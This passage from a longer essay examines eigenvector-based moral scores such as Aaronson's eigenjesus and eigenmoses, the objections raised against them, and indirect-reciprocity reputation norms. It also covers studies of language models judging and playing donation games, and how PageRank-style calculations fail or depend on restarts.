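Molnar, Hammond and Fu (2023), in *Reactive means in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, consider this dependence on company the most serious drawback of Singer-Clark's approach. They also complain that it leaves out accidental moves and that it counts who defected more often without considering who defected first. Their alternative is to average a bot's conduct over all possible opponents of a simple type, whose chance of cooperating depends only on the other player's last move. They calculate four such averages:

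- how seldom the bot is the first to break off mutual cooperation
- how often it cooperates
- how much better it treats cooperators than defectors
- how often it copies its opponent's last move

All four go with earning fewer points in the game, two of them strongly and two weakly.

A bot's score on these measures doesn't depend on who else is playing, but the measures also lose the circular definition of goodness. They depend only on how the bot and its opponent treat each other, so a bot's score doesn't fall when it helps an opponent who is cruel to everyone else. If being good includes telling good people from bad ones, a moral score seems bound to depend somewhat on the company an agent keeps, because someone who has met only good people has never had to make that distinction.

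### A hostile minority

Aaronson offers a harder case, in which 98 agents are always kind to one another and always cruel to two others, whom they recognise by a trivial feature such as a long nose. The two are kind to each other and cruel to the 98 in return. Each agent counts as kind to itself.

With entries of 0 and 1, the matrix splits into two blocks of 1s, because each majority agent is kind to 98 agents and each minority agent is kind to two. If everyone starts with one credit, each majority agent has 98 after the first round and 9,604 after the second, while each minority agent has 2 and then 4. If the scores are rescaled after each round, the minority's share shrinks towards zero. The matrix's non-zero eigenvalues are 98 and 2, and the leading eigenvector gives every majority agent 1 and every minority agent 0.

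The eigenvalue 2 also has an eigenvector, which gives each minority agent a score of 1 and each majority agent a score of 0. These scores satisfy the circular definition equally well, because the two minority agents are good and cooperate with the good, while the other 98 cooperate only with agents who score 0. The method uses the majority's eigenvector because its eigenvalue, 98, is larger than 2. If the groups had 51 and 49 members, the smaller group would still score 0. When a commenter asked whether the other eigenvectors might represent competing moralities, Aaronson replied that they can be used to identify clusters other than the main one, such as the minority here.

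If the matrix entries are 1 for kindness and −1 for cruelty, we can label each majority agent +1 and each minority agent −1. The entry for any two agents is the product of their labels, since members of the same group are kind to each other and members of different groups are cruel. Multiplying the matrix by the list of labels gives the same list times 100, so the labels are an eigenvector with eigenvalue 100. Every other eigenvalue is zero. Under eigenmoses, the majority therefore score as perfectly good and the minority as perfectly evil.

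But an eigenvector multiplied by −1 is still an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue, so scores of −1 for the majority and +1 for the minority solve the equation equally well. The Perron–Frobenius theorem doesn't settle which solution to use, because it doesn't cover matrices with negative entries. Which group counts as good therefore depends on something outside the equation, such as the starting credits. If everyone starts with one credit, each majority agent gets 98 − 2 = 96 in the first round and each minority agent gets −96, so the majority counts as good. If each minority agent started with 50 credits and each majority agent with one, the signs would be reversed, and further rounds would not change them.

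Aaronson says that many people's morality worked like this for much of history, but he expects the result to make modern readers uncomfortable. One commenter accepted it, arguing that the Dalai Lama does not think oppression entitles Tibetans to behave badly towards the Chinese majority, and that a minority that answers cruelty with cruelty therefore deserves its low score.

The calculation partly supports this. If the two are kind to everyone despite how the 98 treat them, their eigenjesus score rises from 0 to 1.02 times the majority's, and their eigenmoses score rises from −1 times to 1.04 times the majority's, so their low scores were entirely due to hitting back. However, tormenting two harmless people barely lowers the scores of the 98, because they are kind to nearly everybody they deal with. Under this method, cruelty lowers a score more when there are more victims. If 60 agents persecuted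 40 who were kind to everyone, the persecutors would get a third of their victims' eigenjesus score.

### A crime syndicate and a persecuted minority

Luca Trevisan, another theoretical computer scientist, raised what Aaronson came to regard as perhaps the most glaring objection. The members of a crime syndicate are loyal to one another and hostile to everyone else, who are hostile in return. The same is true of a persecuted minority that hates its persecutors. Because the two cases produce the same matrix, any score that depends only on the matrix must be the same for both, whether or not it uses eigenvectors.

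In Trevisan's smallest example, a man gropes a woman and she punches him. Neither has been nice to the other, so the matrix treats them alike. The order of events separates them, and Trevisan defends the kindergarten complaint "he started it" as a serious moral argument. Trevisan adds that in most conflicts the oppressed want to go back over how things came about, while their oppressors prefer to consider only the present situation.

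Aaronson had already acknowledged in his post that the scores ignore which agent defected first. He accepted the objection and proposed a new definition, under which a moral agent starts defecting only against agents it has good reason to believe are immoral. This definition accounts for both the order of events and what the agent knew, so someone who shuns a stranger for their looks has behaved badly even if the stranger later turns out to be immoral.

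Aaronson did not turn this definition into a formula. A simple version might count justified retaliation as if it were cooperation. For the 98 and the two, it gives these scores, scaled so that each majority agent has 1:

| Who started it | Minority's eigenjesus | Minority's eigenmoses |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody keeps track (original method) | 0 | −1 |
| The majority | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| The minority | 0 | −1.04 |

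The new rule distinguishes the persecuted minority from the syndicate. But it still rates the persecutors almost as highly as their victims, because they persecute only two people. Even with a better record of who started the conflict, the score still adds up all of an agent's dealings, so the problem of the murderous surgeon remains.

Commenters found other difficulties. One pointed out that the calculation would now need a separate matrix for each agent at each moment, to represent what that agent knew about everyone else. It isn't obvious that any simple linear algebra could combine these matrices. An agent meeting a stranger could also justify any behaviour by claiming to have suspected the worst, unless the rules required it to presume innocence. Aaronson also asked how long an agent may go on punishing someone who has reformed.

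Another commenter, Ilya Shpitser, doubted that adding time would be enough, because a record of rounds of the prisoner's dilemma is so simple that very different moral stories will always fit it. Aaronson was more optimistic, at least about tournaments in which bots can learn how others have behaved. He thought it should be possible to identify the good and bad bots in those tournaments in a way that roughly matches people's intuitions, and he invited readers to send counterexamples.

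It is also much harder to establish who started a conflict outside a tournament. A log of moves records which bot defected first, but two peoples with a long history of conflict will usually each date it from something the other did. Evolutionary biologists have for decades studied rules that update reputations after every act, and these rules at least take the order of events into account.

### Plato's objection

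Aaronson wrote the post partly because the same idea had just appeared in *Plato at the Googleplex*, by the novelist Rebecca Newberger Goldstein. In the book, Plato visits Google's headquarters, where a programmer named Marcus tells him that PageRank has solved the problem of defining justice. In his scheme, millions of people would give their moral judgments and rate one another's. The most reliable judgments would be those that the most reliable people considered reliable.

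Marcus's version uses different data from Aaronson's. Aaronson's matrix records how agents treat one another, and the result is a score for each agent. Marcus's records what people think, and the result is a set of answers to moral questions. (Aaronson's post goes on to propose something closer to this for political decisions, under the name "eigendemocracy".)

Plato's reply applies to both. PageRank has many variants, and they give different answers. Choosing one is already a moral choice, so the calculation cannot be the ultimate basis of morality.

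Singer-Clark's tournament supports Plato. Always-cooperate came first under one score and in the bottom half under the other, and the record of play doesn't show which result is right. To choose between them, one must first decide whether it is wrong to be kind to the wicked, a moral question people have always disagreed about. Molnar and colleagues likewise start with four ideas of justice and end up with four measures.

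In a discussion with Aaronson and Singer-Clark, a Buddhist commenter suggested scoring each bot by how much its presence increased total cooperation. Aaronson asked whether a terrorist would then be good if the attack led millions of people to draw closer to their families. Singer-Clark thought the measure was still interesting enough to simulate, by running the tournament with and without each bot. But Aaronson would not approve of terrorism even if its benefits outweighed its harm, because a society that permits murder for the greater good could not function. Here too, Aaronson was judging the metric by a moral conviction that did not come from a tournament.

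Aaronson agrees with Plato that no such calculation can be the foundation of morality, but thinks this matters less than it seems. Google's engineers needed some prior idea of importance to design PageRank and judge its results, so PageRank can't be the foundation of importance either, but it was still useful enough to change the world.

The comparison with Google is weaker than it looks, because a moral score can't be tested the way a search ranking can. As one commenter observed, Google's users can tell it whether a ranking is any good. People who search for something know fairly soon whether they have found it, so engineers who disagree about two formulas can try both. The nearest test for a moral score is people's intuitions about particular cases, which Aaronson relies on throughout. Intuitions can show that a formula is bad, as they did in the case of the 98 and the two, but they are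 much less help in choosing between eigenjesus and eigenmoses, because people's intuitions conflict on that question.

### Morality or popularity?

Aaronson's post also started an argument on LessWrong, a forum popular with people interested in rationality and AI, under the title *Scott Aaronson on Google, Breaking Circularity and Eigenmorality*. One participant said that Aaronson was discussing popularity and the way people form clusters, not morality. Another complained that the method would rate a person as immoral if nobody would cooperate with them because of their ugly face.

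Taken literally, this is a mistake, because being disliked doesn't lower an agent's score. The score comes from the agent's own row. An ugly person who is kind to everyone gets the highest possible eigenjesus score, however badly others behave. Singer-Clark made the same point in the comments to a reader who had assumed the method works like PageRank, where links from others raise a page's rank.

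Peter Erwin, a commenter on Aaronson's post, gave a better description when he said that the method measures something like "the product of in-group solidarity and group size". This is almost exactly right for eigenjesus. If two groups never cooperate with each other, each group's eigenvalue is its size times the rate at which its members cooperate among themselves, and only the group with the larger eigenvalue gets positive scores. Suppose that 60 agents cooperate with one another half the time and 40 others always cooperate with one another. The eigenvalues are 30 and 40, so the 40 get positive scores and the 60 get zero. Erwin concluded that, by this measure, disciplined armies would be among the most moral institutions, and Germany and the Soviet Union would have been the moral side when they invaded Poland in 1939.

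The method therefore rewards a particular kind of conformity. A LessWrong participant gave the example of a village that unites to burn a witch. If the witch has always been kind to everybody, she slightly outscores her neighbours, and so does a villager who is kind both to her and to them. But if a villager is so disgusted by the burning that they cut off all dealings with the others, their eigenjesus score falls to roughly a hundredth of everyone else's in a village of about a hundred. Refusing to cooperate with bad people is half of Aaronson's definition, but the dissenter gets no credit for it because the calculation doesn't rate the villagers as bad.

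Participants in both discussions suggested repairs. One was an "eigenSinger" score, which would give agents extra credit for cooperating with people they hadn't cooperated with before. Another was to find the clusters first and then judge how each cluster treats the others, so that a cluster's size would no longer matter. Applied to the 98 and the two, this second repair leaves two symmetrical groups, each kind to its own members and cruel to the other group. Eigenjesus therefore cannot rank them, and eigenmoses rates one good and the other evil without determining which is which. That seems better than siding with the majority, since by Trevisan's argument the matrix doesn't contain enough information to decide between them.

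Defenders and critics disagreed partly about what kind of theory Aaronson was offering. One defender took it as descriptive, an attempt to explain the moral intuitions people have rather than to say which ones they should have. On that reading, a failure such as the case of the 98 and the two shows that the explanation is incomplete, but the general approach may still be promising. A critic answered that even a description has to justify its labels, and that the dispute was about whether a cluster could be called "moral" at all.

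Philosophers have had a similar argument about evolutionary game theory, which models how successful strategies spread. *A morality evolutionary game theory can model* reports that some critics think these models have failed to capture anything properly called morality, and that others think they never could. The paper argues that they can capture morality under at least one existing account of what it is.

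Researchers can avoid the problem by using the scores to describe behavior without judging it morally. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), a study using the iterated prisoner's dilemma, lists eigenjesus and eigenmoses among a strategy's "behavioral traits", alongside how often it forgives and retaliates. A high eigenmoses score then means only that a player cooperated with cooperators and defected against defectors.

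The most direct objection to the definition came from a LessWrong participant, who argued that morality means cooperating with good *actions* and punishing bad ones, so the method needs a separate ranking of actions before it can begin. Another replied that the method is meant to do without such a ranking, by inferring which actions are good from the conduct of people who cooperate with one another. But it does start with a very short ranking of actions, because someone has to decide which ones count as cooperation. The rules settle this in the prisoner's dilemma, but in ordinary life people often disagree about it. Singer-Clark and a critic disagreed, for example, over whether the method could make sense of the Allies' cooperation with Stalin. Singer-Clark thought it could, because Stalin was opposing Hitler, but conceded that it couldn't express the view that cooperating with Stalin was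 right on that occasion and wrong on others.

### How far reflective equilibrium helps

Aaronson's deeper defence is that any account of morality will run into this circle. Being nice is good, except to evildoers. Evildoers are people who aren't nice to others, unless those others are evildoers themselves, and so on. Aaronson argues that the only way to stop the regress is to require a "reflective equilibrium" among one's judgments, and eigenmorality is an attempt to express that requirement mathematically.

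Reflective equilibrium, a term associated with the philosopher John Rawls, is what people reach when they compare their general principles with their judgments about particular cases and revise whichever seems less secure until the two agree. An eigenvector resembles this in that every score is consistent with all the others. But consistency doesn't determine a single set of scores. In the example of the 98 agents and the two, two sets of scores satisfy the eigenjesus equation, and reversing the sign of every score in any eigenmoses solution gives another solution.

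The calculation also adjusts only the scores, keeping the principle and the evidence fixed, whereas a person seeking reflective equilibrium can also revise the principle. Aaronson and Trevisan both concluded that the definition had left out who started a conflict, and the calculation could not have produced that conclusion.

Singer-Clark's own defence of the project is closer to what Rawls had in mind. When an exact formula gives a terrible answer, people can trace the answer back through the mathematics to the assumption that produced it, then change the formula or occasionally decide that their intuition was wrong. On this view, people need not obey the formula, and having it leaves them no worse off as long as they are willing to revise it. The exchange with Trevisan followed this pattern and produced a better definition than Aaronson's original. The people arguing about the eigenvector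 reached the equilibrium, using judgments about syndicates and minorities that did not come from the eigenvector itself.

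## Does judging people by whom they help sustain cooperation?

Evolutionary biologists study a version of "cooperate with the good", called indirect reciprocity, in which reputations change after every act. I help you because you helped others, and someone else may later help me because I helped you. This can work among strangers if they know enough about one another, whereas direct reciprocity, as in tit-for-tat, requires the same two agents to meet repeatedly. Stannat (2020), in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms in P2P Networks*, gives a rule of thumb from the biological literature that, for indirect reciprocity to sustain cooperation, the chance of knowing a stranger's reputation must exceed the cost of helping divided by the benefit.

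The usual model is the donation game. Each round randomly pairs two agents as donor and recipient. The donor can pay a cost c to give the recipient a larger benefit b, or refuse. Observers then label the donor "good" or "bad" according to a shared rule, called a norm, and leave the recipient's label unchanged.

Under many norms, the donor's new label depends on whether the recipient was good, which depends on something the recipient did earlier. Eigenmorality has the same circularity, but here observers judge each act by the reputations that stand when it happens, so nobody has to find a set of scores that satisfies the definition all at once. The model needs starting reputations, but they usually stop mattering. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) explains that if everyone shares the same opinions, occasional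 mistakes in assigning reputations make the long-run outcome independent of the starting point. Restarts in PageRank likewise make the final scores independent of the initial ones.

### Image scoring, standing and stern judging

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed the simplest norm, image scoring, in 1998. In its two-label form, a donor becomes good by helping and bad by refusing, whoever the recipient is. Donors should help good recipients and refuse bad ones. But a donor who refuses a bad recipient becomes bad, an inconsistency that Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021) describe in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*.

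Standing removes the inconsistency because, in its simple form, a donor becomes bad only by refusing a good recipient. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, studied a stricter norm, under which helping a bad recipient also makes a donor bad. Shunning is harsher still, since a donor paired with a bad recipient becomes bad whether they help or refuse.

| Norm | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
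|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Suppose five agents all start with good reputations. A selfishly refuses to help B, and everyone after that does what the norm requires:

| Meeting | Image scoring | Simple standing |
|---|---|---|
| A refuses B | A becomes bad | A becomes bad |
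| C refuses A | C becomes bad | C stays good |
| D meets C | D refuses and becomes bad | D helps and stays good |
| E meets D | E refuses and becomes bad | E helps and stays good |

Under image scoring, four agents have lost their good reputations because of one selfish act, although three of them followed the norm. Stern judging assigns the same reputations as standing throughout this sequence. If C had helped A, C would be good under standing but bad under stern judging.

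Image scoring also gives agents a reason to break its rule of helping only good recipients. Glynatsi and colleagues calculate what a good reputation is worth under norms like these, which ignore the donor's previous reputation. A label lasts until the agent next acts as a donor, and on average the agent is a recipient once before then. A good recipient gets b and a bad one gets nothing, so a good reputation is worth b. Since b is more than c, agents gain by helping whenever it makes the difference between a good label and a bad one. Under image scoring, helping always makes that difference, even when the recipient is bad. But if donors help everyone, agents who never help do best. Under standing and stern judging, refusing a bad recipient doesn't harm a donor's reputation, so donors have no reason to help one.

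### The leading eight

Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for norms that sustain cooperation. They allowed a donor's new label to depend on the act, the recipient's label and the donor's own previous label. According to Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020), in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, this gave 4,096 candidates, of which eight could stabilise cooperation. These "leading eight" have four principles in common:

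- Good donors help good recipients, and stay good by doing so.
- Refusing a good recipient makes a donor bad.
- Good donors refuse bad recipients, and stay good.
- Bad donors can become good again by helping a good recipient.

Image scoring fails the third. The principles leave three cases open, and the two possible verdicts in each case give eight norms:

| Norm | Good donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor refuses a bad recipient |
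|---|---|---|---|
| L1, standing | Good | Good | Bad |
| L2, consistent standing | Bad | Good | Bad |
| L3, simple standing | Good | Good | Good |
| L4 | Good | Bad | Good |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good |
| L6, stern judging | Bad | Bad | Good |
| L7, staying | Good | Bad | Bad |
| L8, judging | Bad | Bad | Bad |

A bad donor who meets a bad recipient should help under L1 and L2 and refuse under the other six.

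These norms are stable in a specific sense. If everyone follows one of them, a rare agent who behaves differently earns strictly less, provided that b exceeds c and mistakes are very rare. The proof also assumes that everyone agrees about everyone's reputation, and that the deviant can change its own behaviour but not how others assess it. Frequent mistakes make the condition stricter. For simple standing and stern judging, Glynatsi and colleagues find that cooperation is stable only if

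b/c > 1 / ((1 − 2μ)(1 − e)(1 − m)),

where μ is the chance of assigning the wrong label, e the chance that a donor who means to help fails to, and m the chance that a refusal looks like help. If all three are 5%, the benefit must be at least 1.23 times the cost.

Stability doesn't guarantee that cooperation will arise in the first place. A population in which nobody ever helps is stable in the same sense.

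### Stern judging and eigenmoses

Stern judging rewards and penalises the same acts as eigenmoses. The main difference is that eigenmoses adds up all of an agent's dealings, whereas stern judging counts only the latest one. A wrongdoer can therefore regain good standing quickly under stern judging, but one small favour to a good agent also wipes out any previous offence, however serious.

Stern judging follows the order of events, but it only briefly overcomes the objection that eigenmoses ignores who started a conflict. Suppose the 98 agents and the two they persecute all start with good reputations, and observers make no mistakes. A majority agent who refuses to help one of the two gets a bad reputation, and the victim can then refuse to help that agent without blame. But the majority agent will probably deal with another member of the majority next, and helping that member restores its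 good reputation. If the victim refuses to help it after that, the refusal counts as unprovoked.

The reputations almost always settle with the 98 good and the two bad. The two then stay bad if they keep to their habits, because even helping each other counts as helping a bad agent. The reverse assignment, with the 98 bad and the two good, would also be stable. No other assignment would be, so stern judging has the same two solutions here as eigenmoses.

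### When observers judge for themselves

In practice, observers see different acts and sometimes misread them, so each has a private list of who is good. Stacking these lists gives an image matrix, a kind of trust matrix whose entry in row i, column j is 1 if agent i regards agent j as good and 0 otherwise. The rows can diverge unless reputations are public, in which case they are all the same.

How far observers' opinions drift apart depends on the norm. Suppose two observers see the same act but disagree about whether the recipient is good. Under image scoring they still agree about the donor, because the recipient's reputation is irrelevant. Under simple standing they disagree about the donor only if the donor refused to help. Under stern judging they disagree about the donor whether or not the donor helped.

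Disagreement between observers can grow quickly under stern judging. Suppose two observers start in complete agreement and each misreads 5% of acts at random. If every agent acts once per round and the observers judge by the previous round's reputations, they disagree about 9.5% of agents after one round and about 17% after two. Eventually they disagree about half, as they would by chance.

In simulations, Okada, Sasaki and Nakai found that private judging made cooperation unstable (*Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators*, 2017). According to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), Christian Hilbe and colleagues identified conditions in 2018 under which the leading eight become unstable once observers disagree.

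In a 2021 study, Schmid, Hilbe and other colleagues simulated 90 agents, of whom a third followed standing (L1), a third always helped and a third never helped. Without mistakes, the standing agents judged everyone correctly. When observers misread 5% of acts, the standing agents regarded one another as bad 11.6% of the time, more than twice the error rate, and regarded agents who never helped as good 7.5% of the time.

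The researchers then let 50 agents copy whoever was earning more. Each act of help gave the recipient five times what the helper gave up, and each observer saw 90% of acts. Over the long run, the population spent 30% of the time following standing, 4% always helping and 66% never helping. Agents who always help could spread among those who follow standing, and agents who never help then exploited the ones who always did. Standing occasionally returned. Of the leading eight, only consistent standing prevailed more than half the time. Under five of the others, including stern judging, cooperation did not evolve at all.

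*Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) cites a more general theoretical result that no cooperative norm is evolutionarily stable if observers' opinions are statistically independent. A remedy therefore has to bring those opinions closer together.

### Forgiveness, graded scores and shared opinions

Forgiveness helps tit-for-tat recover from mistakes, but it didn't help standing agents. When Schmid and colleagues had these agents randomly label some donors good who should have been bad, the share of time in which nobody helped rose from 66% to 79%. Private forgiveness creates new disagreements because other observers don't know about it. Occasionally helping a bad recipient did less harm, since others could see it, and slightly benefited the staying norm.

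Graded scores work better than two labels. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023) replaced the labels with scores from −5 to 5. Each act moved the donor's score up or down by one, and a score of zero or more counted as good, so a single misreading rarely changed anyone's status. In otherwise similar simulations, the population now followed standing, consistent standing or staying more than 80% of the time, and judging almost 70%. Under the first three, agents helped in over 80% of encounters even when observers misread one act in ten.

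The other four norms, including stern judging, still failed to sustain cooperation. All four count a bad agent as good for refusing to help another bad agent, so agents who never help anyone can gain good standing by refusing one another. Somewhat coarser scores produced more cooperation than the finest scale, because on the finest scale a long record of good conduct protects an agent for some time after it stops helping.

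Another approach is to have a few observers decide for everyone who is good. In *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin (2021) modelled an institution that pools its observers' opinions and announces the result. Two observers were typically enough to get most of the benefit. Stern judging and simple standing worked best when the institution required all its observers to agree before calling an agent good. Image scoring and shunning worked best when one favourable opinion was enough, perhaps because tolerance stops one bad encounter from setting off a chain of refusals. Agents also learned to rely on the institution by copying others who did well.

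Like EigenTrust's seeds, these observers strongly influence everyone's reputation. In the model, they can make mistakes but can't take bribes. Radzvilavicius and colleagues also discuss empathy, in which an observer judges a donor by the donor's opinion of the recipient. This restores cooperation too, but a donor can exploit it by pretending to think badly of everyone who needs help.

Gossip can lead agents to agree without an institution. In the DeGroot model, which Wu and Silva use, agents repeatedly replace their opinions with an average of their neighbours' opinions. On a fixed network this is power iteration. If the network's normalised matrix is irreducible and primitive, all agents end up with the same opinion, and each agent's influence on it is that agent's score in the leading eigenvector. Wu and Silva point out that the shared opinion may still be wrong.

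Wu and Silva tested gossip among learning agents whose contacts changed constantly. How far gossip travelled affected cooperation in both games they used. In one, where agents gather apples that regrow only if some are left, gossip made the agents more peaceful and raised their earnings. But Wu and Silva made each agent's reputation part of the reward it learned from, so the agents had a direct incentive to look good, apart from any help a good reputation brought them.

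### How people judge

Laboratory experiments have repeatedly found that people help those who help others, according to *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions*. In a 2007 experiment described in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, participants also relied on gossip, even when it was unreliable. It is less clear whether people judging a donor consider whom the donor helped or refused to help. Yamamoto and colleagues cite one study in which people mostly looked only at the donor's own record, and others in which people used information about the recipient even when they had to give something up to get it.

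Their own three experiments, each with 200 people recruited online in Japan, tested this directly. In the first, a restaurant worker either agreed or refused to take over a colleague's night shift. The colleague was either hardworking and always willing to cover for others, or someone who often skipped shifts for selfish reasons. The second experiment was about giving a neighbour personal advice, and the third described a donation game. Participants rated the donor on a scale from 3 to 15, whose midpoint is 9. These are the median ratings:

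| Donor's act | Night shift | Advice | Donation game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Helps a bad recipient | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Refuses a bad recipient | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Refuses a good recipient | 6 | 6 | 8 |

People judged donors much more harshly for refusing a good recipient than for refusing a bad one, so they did take the recipient into account. But helping a bad recipient earned nearly as much approval as helping a good one, and refusing a bad recipient earned neither approval nor blame, so people were not following stern judging. Ratings of these refusals clustered around the middle instead of forming two peaks, which means the neutral median does not come from two opposing groups, one following image scoring and the other standing.

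If a neutral rating means that the donor's reputation stays the same, these verdicts match standing (L1 in the table above). That would be encouraging, because standing is one of the norms that can withstand private mistakes when scores are graded. But some participants may not have known what to think, and rating a story is different from deciding whom to help. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2017) had proposed the staying norm, under which observers withhold judgment whenever the recipient is bad. Yamamoto's participants withheld it only when the donor refused to help such a recipient.

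### Language models as judges and gossips

In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked 21 language models to label donors good or bad in 43,200 short scenarios. Nearly all the models approved of helping a good recipient and disapproved of refusing one. They differed when the recipient was bad. Most fell between image scoring and simple standing, and only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. Irrelevant details, including the gender and cultural background suggested by the characters' names, also affected nearly all the models.

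The researchers then simulated 100 agents who used these norms to judge one another. Helping gave the recipient five times what the helper gave up, and error rates were 1%. When everyone shared the same opinions, agents cooperated about 96% of the time under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. When agents judged privately, Llama's near-stern norm fell from best to worst among the norms compared, with almost no cooperation. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, which was close to image scoring, produced only moderate cooperation but lost much less of it when judgments were private.

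Telling a model that its goal was to maximise cooperation moved it towards image scoring. This shift would help cooperation if agents judge privately, but could reduce it if reputations are public. All of these models are more than a year old, so the results are weak evidence of how current models judge.

Two 2026 studies had language models play the games themselves. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) told eight models to pursue their own long-term interests in a donation game in which no pair met twice. Without gossip, six never helped, and the other two helped 8% and 36% of the time. When recipients could post public comments about donors, all eight helped at least 60% of the time, and five helped at least 94% of the time. Each figure is an average over only five runs, and the three models with the lowest rates varied a lot between runs. When the models knew in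 advance when the game would end, those built for step-by-step reasoning mostly refused to help even with gossip, as game theory predicts.

Zhu and colleagues also added two colluders who never helped, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. Most models still earned more than the colluders because they checked the comments against their own experience. Replacing comments with a 1 or 0 sharply reduced cooperation when the models had no agreed meaning for the digits, and several models did worse even when they had one. Agents can use a comment, but not a single digit, to explain why a donor refused. Every agent could read every comment, so the experiment did not test whether cooperation survives when agents hear different gossip.

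The other study was less favourable to reputation. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of encouraging cooperation among six models in four games: playing repeatedly with the same partner, seeing the records of changing partners, letting a mediator choose their moves, and signing contracts that attach payments to particular actions. Contracts and mediation worked best. Repeated play also produced cooperation, but much of it disappeared when partners changed, even though players could see their new partners' records and information about whom those partners had dealt with. Players in Zhu and colleagues' experiment also read one another's verdicts on past moves. That may explain part of the difference, but the two studies used different games and models too.

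## When does the calculation give no answer or a perverse one?

Eigenvector rankings can fail even when every agent reports its trust accurately and nobody tries to cheat. In the simplest failure, every score falls to zero. Suppose A trusts only B, B trusts only C, and C trusts nobody. Each round passes an agent's score to the agent it trusts. C has no one to pass its score to, so that score is lost, and after three rounds all the scores are zero. Scores also fall to zero in any other group without loops of trust, such as a set of scientific papers that cite only earlier papers.

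PageRank avoids this by treating an agent that trusts no one as trusting everyone equally. On the web, such an agent is a page with no outgoing links, and Langville and Meyer (2004) report in *Deeper Inside PageRank* that these make up 80% of pages in some collections. Brin and Page often left them out of the calculation and added them back afterwards. Langville and Meyer think this was unfair, because a PDF file has no outgoing links but may still have many links from respected pages.

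### Too many answers, or none that the updating reaches

Closed groups cause the opposite problem. Take the three agents from the first worked example, who scored 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and add a second trio who trust one another in the same pattern, with no trust between the two trios. The equation t = tC now has infinitely many solutions. The first trio can score 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 while the second scores zero, or the reverse, or each trio can score 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. Each trio therefore keeps the total it started with. The calculation ranks agents properly within a trio, but any comparison between the trios only reflects how the starting scores were divided between them.

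Repeated updating can fail to reach a fixed point even when there is only one. This happens when two agents trust only each other, or when buyers in a market rate only sellers and sellers rate only buyers. If the buyers start with 70% of the total score, they have 30% after one round and 70% again after two. Averaging each round's scores with those from the round before eventually removes the swing.

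### A trap

In a third kind of failure, the scores settle on a unique answer that makes no sense. Suppose A trusts only B, B gives 99% of its trust to A and 1% to C, and C trusts only itself. In each round, C keeps its own score and gains 1% of B's. The combined score of A and B therefore halves about every 138 rounds, and in the limit C has the entire score, even though the only trust it receives from another agent is 1% of B's.

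The web has many such traps. Its core is the large region whose pages can all reach one another, and Vigna notes that without restarts, every page in the core would very probably score zero. Langville and Meyer point out that when there are several traps, the final scores also depend heavily on the starting scores.

### What restarts guarantee

Restarts give every normalised matrix exactly one answer. For uniform restarts this follows from the Perron–Frobenius theorem, but a more direct argument covers any restart distribution, including one that favours a few seeds. Suppose we run the calculation twice on the same matrix from different starting scores, and after each round we add up the absolute differences between the two runs' scores for each agent. The restarts are the same in both runs, so they cancel. The remaining differences are multiplied by 1 − a and passed along the normalised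 links, which can spread or cancel them but cannot increase their total. With a = 0.15, the total difference therefore shrinks by at least 15% per round, and both runs converge to the same scores.

In 2003, Taher Haveliwala and Sepandar Kamvar proved the corresponding result about eigenvalues, and *Notes on the Second Eigenvalue of the Google Matrix* (Nussbaum, 2003) gave a simpler proof. With restarts included, the matrix's second-largest eigenvalue is at most 1 − a in absolute value. It is exactly 1 − a if the original matrix has two or more closed groups, because then only the restarts reduce differences between the groups' totals.

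A low restart probability therefore makes the calculation slow. By Langville and Meyer's formula, lowering the restart probability a from 0.15 to 0.01 multiplies the number of rounds by about 16. Without restarts, there may be no useful limit. Shepelyansky (2010), in *Spectral properties of the Google matrix of the World Wide Web*, found no gap between the largest eigenvalue and those just below it in networks that included university websites.

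### Who receives the restarts

The calculation can give a unique answer that the links don't support. In the example of the two trios, each trio keeps 1 − a of its total in every round and receives a times its share of the restarts, so at the fixed point its total equals its share of the restarts, however small a is. Each trio gets half if restarts go to all six agents equally, and the second gets nothing if they go only to the first. The links don't show which trio deserves more, so whoever chooses the restart distribution decides how the total is split between the trios.

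The choice also matters when the links do connect the agents. These are the scores in the trap example, with a = 0.15 wherever there are restarts:

| Restarts go to | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All three equally | 0.323 | 0.325 | 0.352 |
| A only | 0.527 | 0.448 | 0.025 |
| C only | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Uniform restarts cut C's score to 35%, but C still ranks first because it keeps all the score it gets from restarts, while A and B lose a little of theirs. Restarting only at A gives a more sensible ranking, but the designer must already know that A deserves the restarts.

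Search engines can use this dependence deliberately. *Topic-Sensitive PageRank* describes a system that calculates 16 rankings of the same web, each restarting at pages on a different topic, then combines them, weighting each by how closely its topic matches the user's query. Receiving restarts doesn't guarantee first place, however. In Kamvar and colleagues' EigenTrust simulations, seeds scored above average but rarely highest.

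### How often to restart

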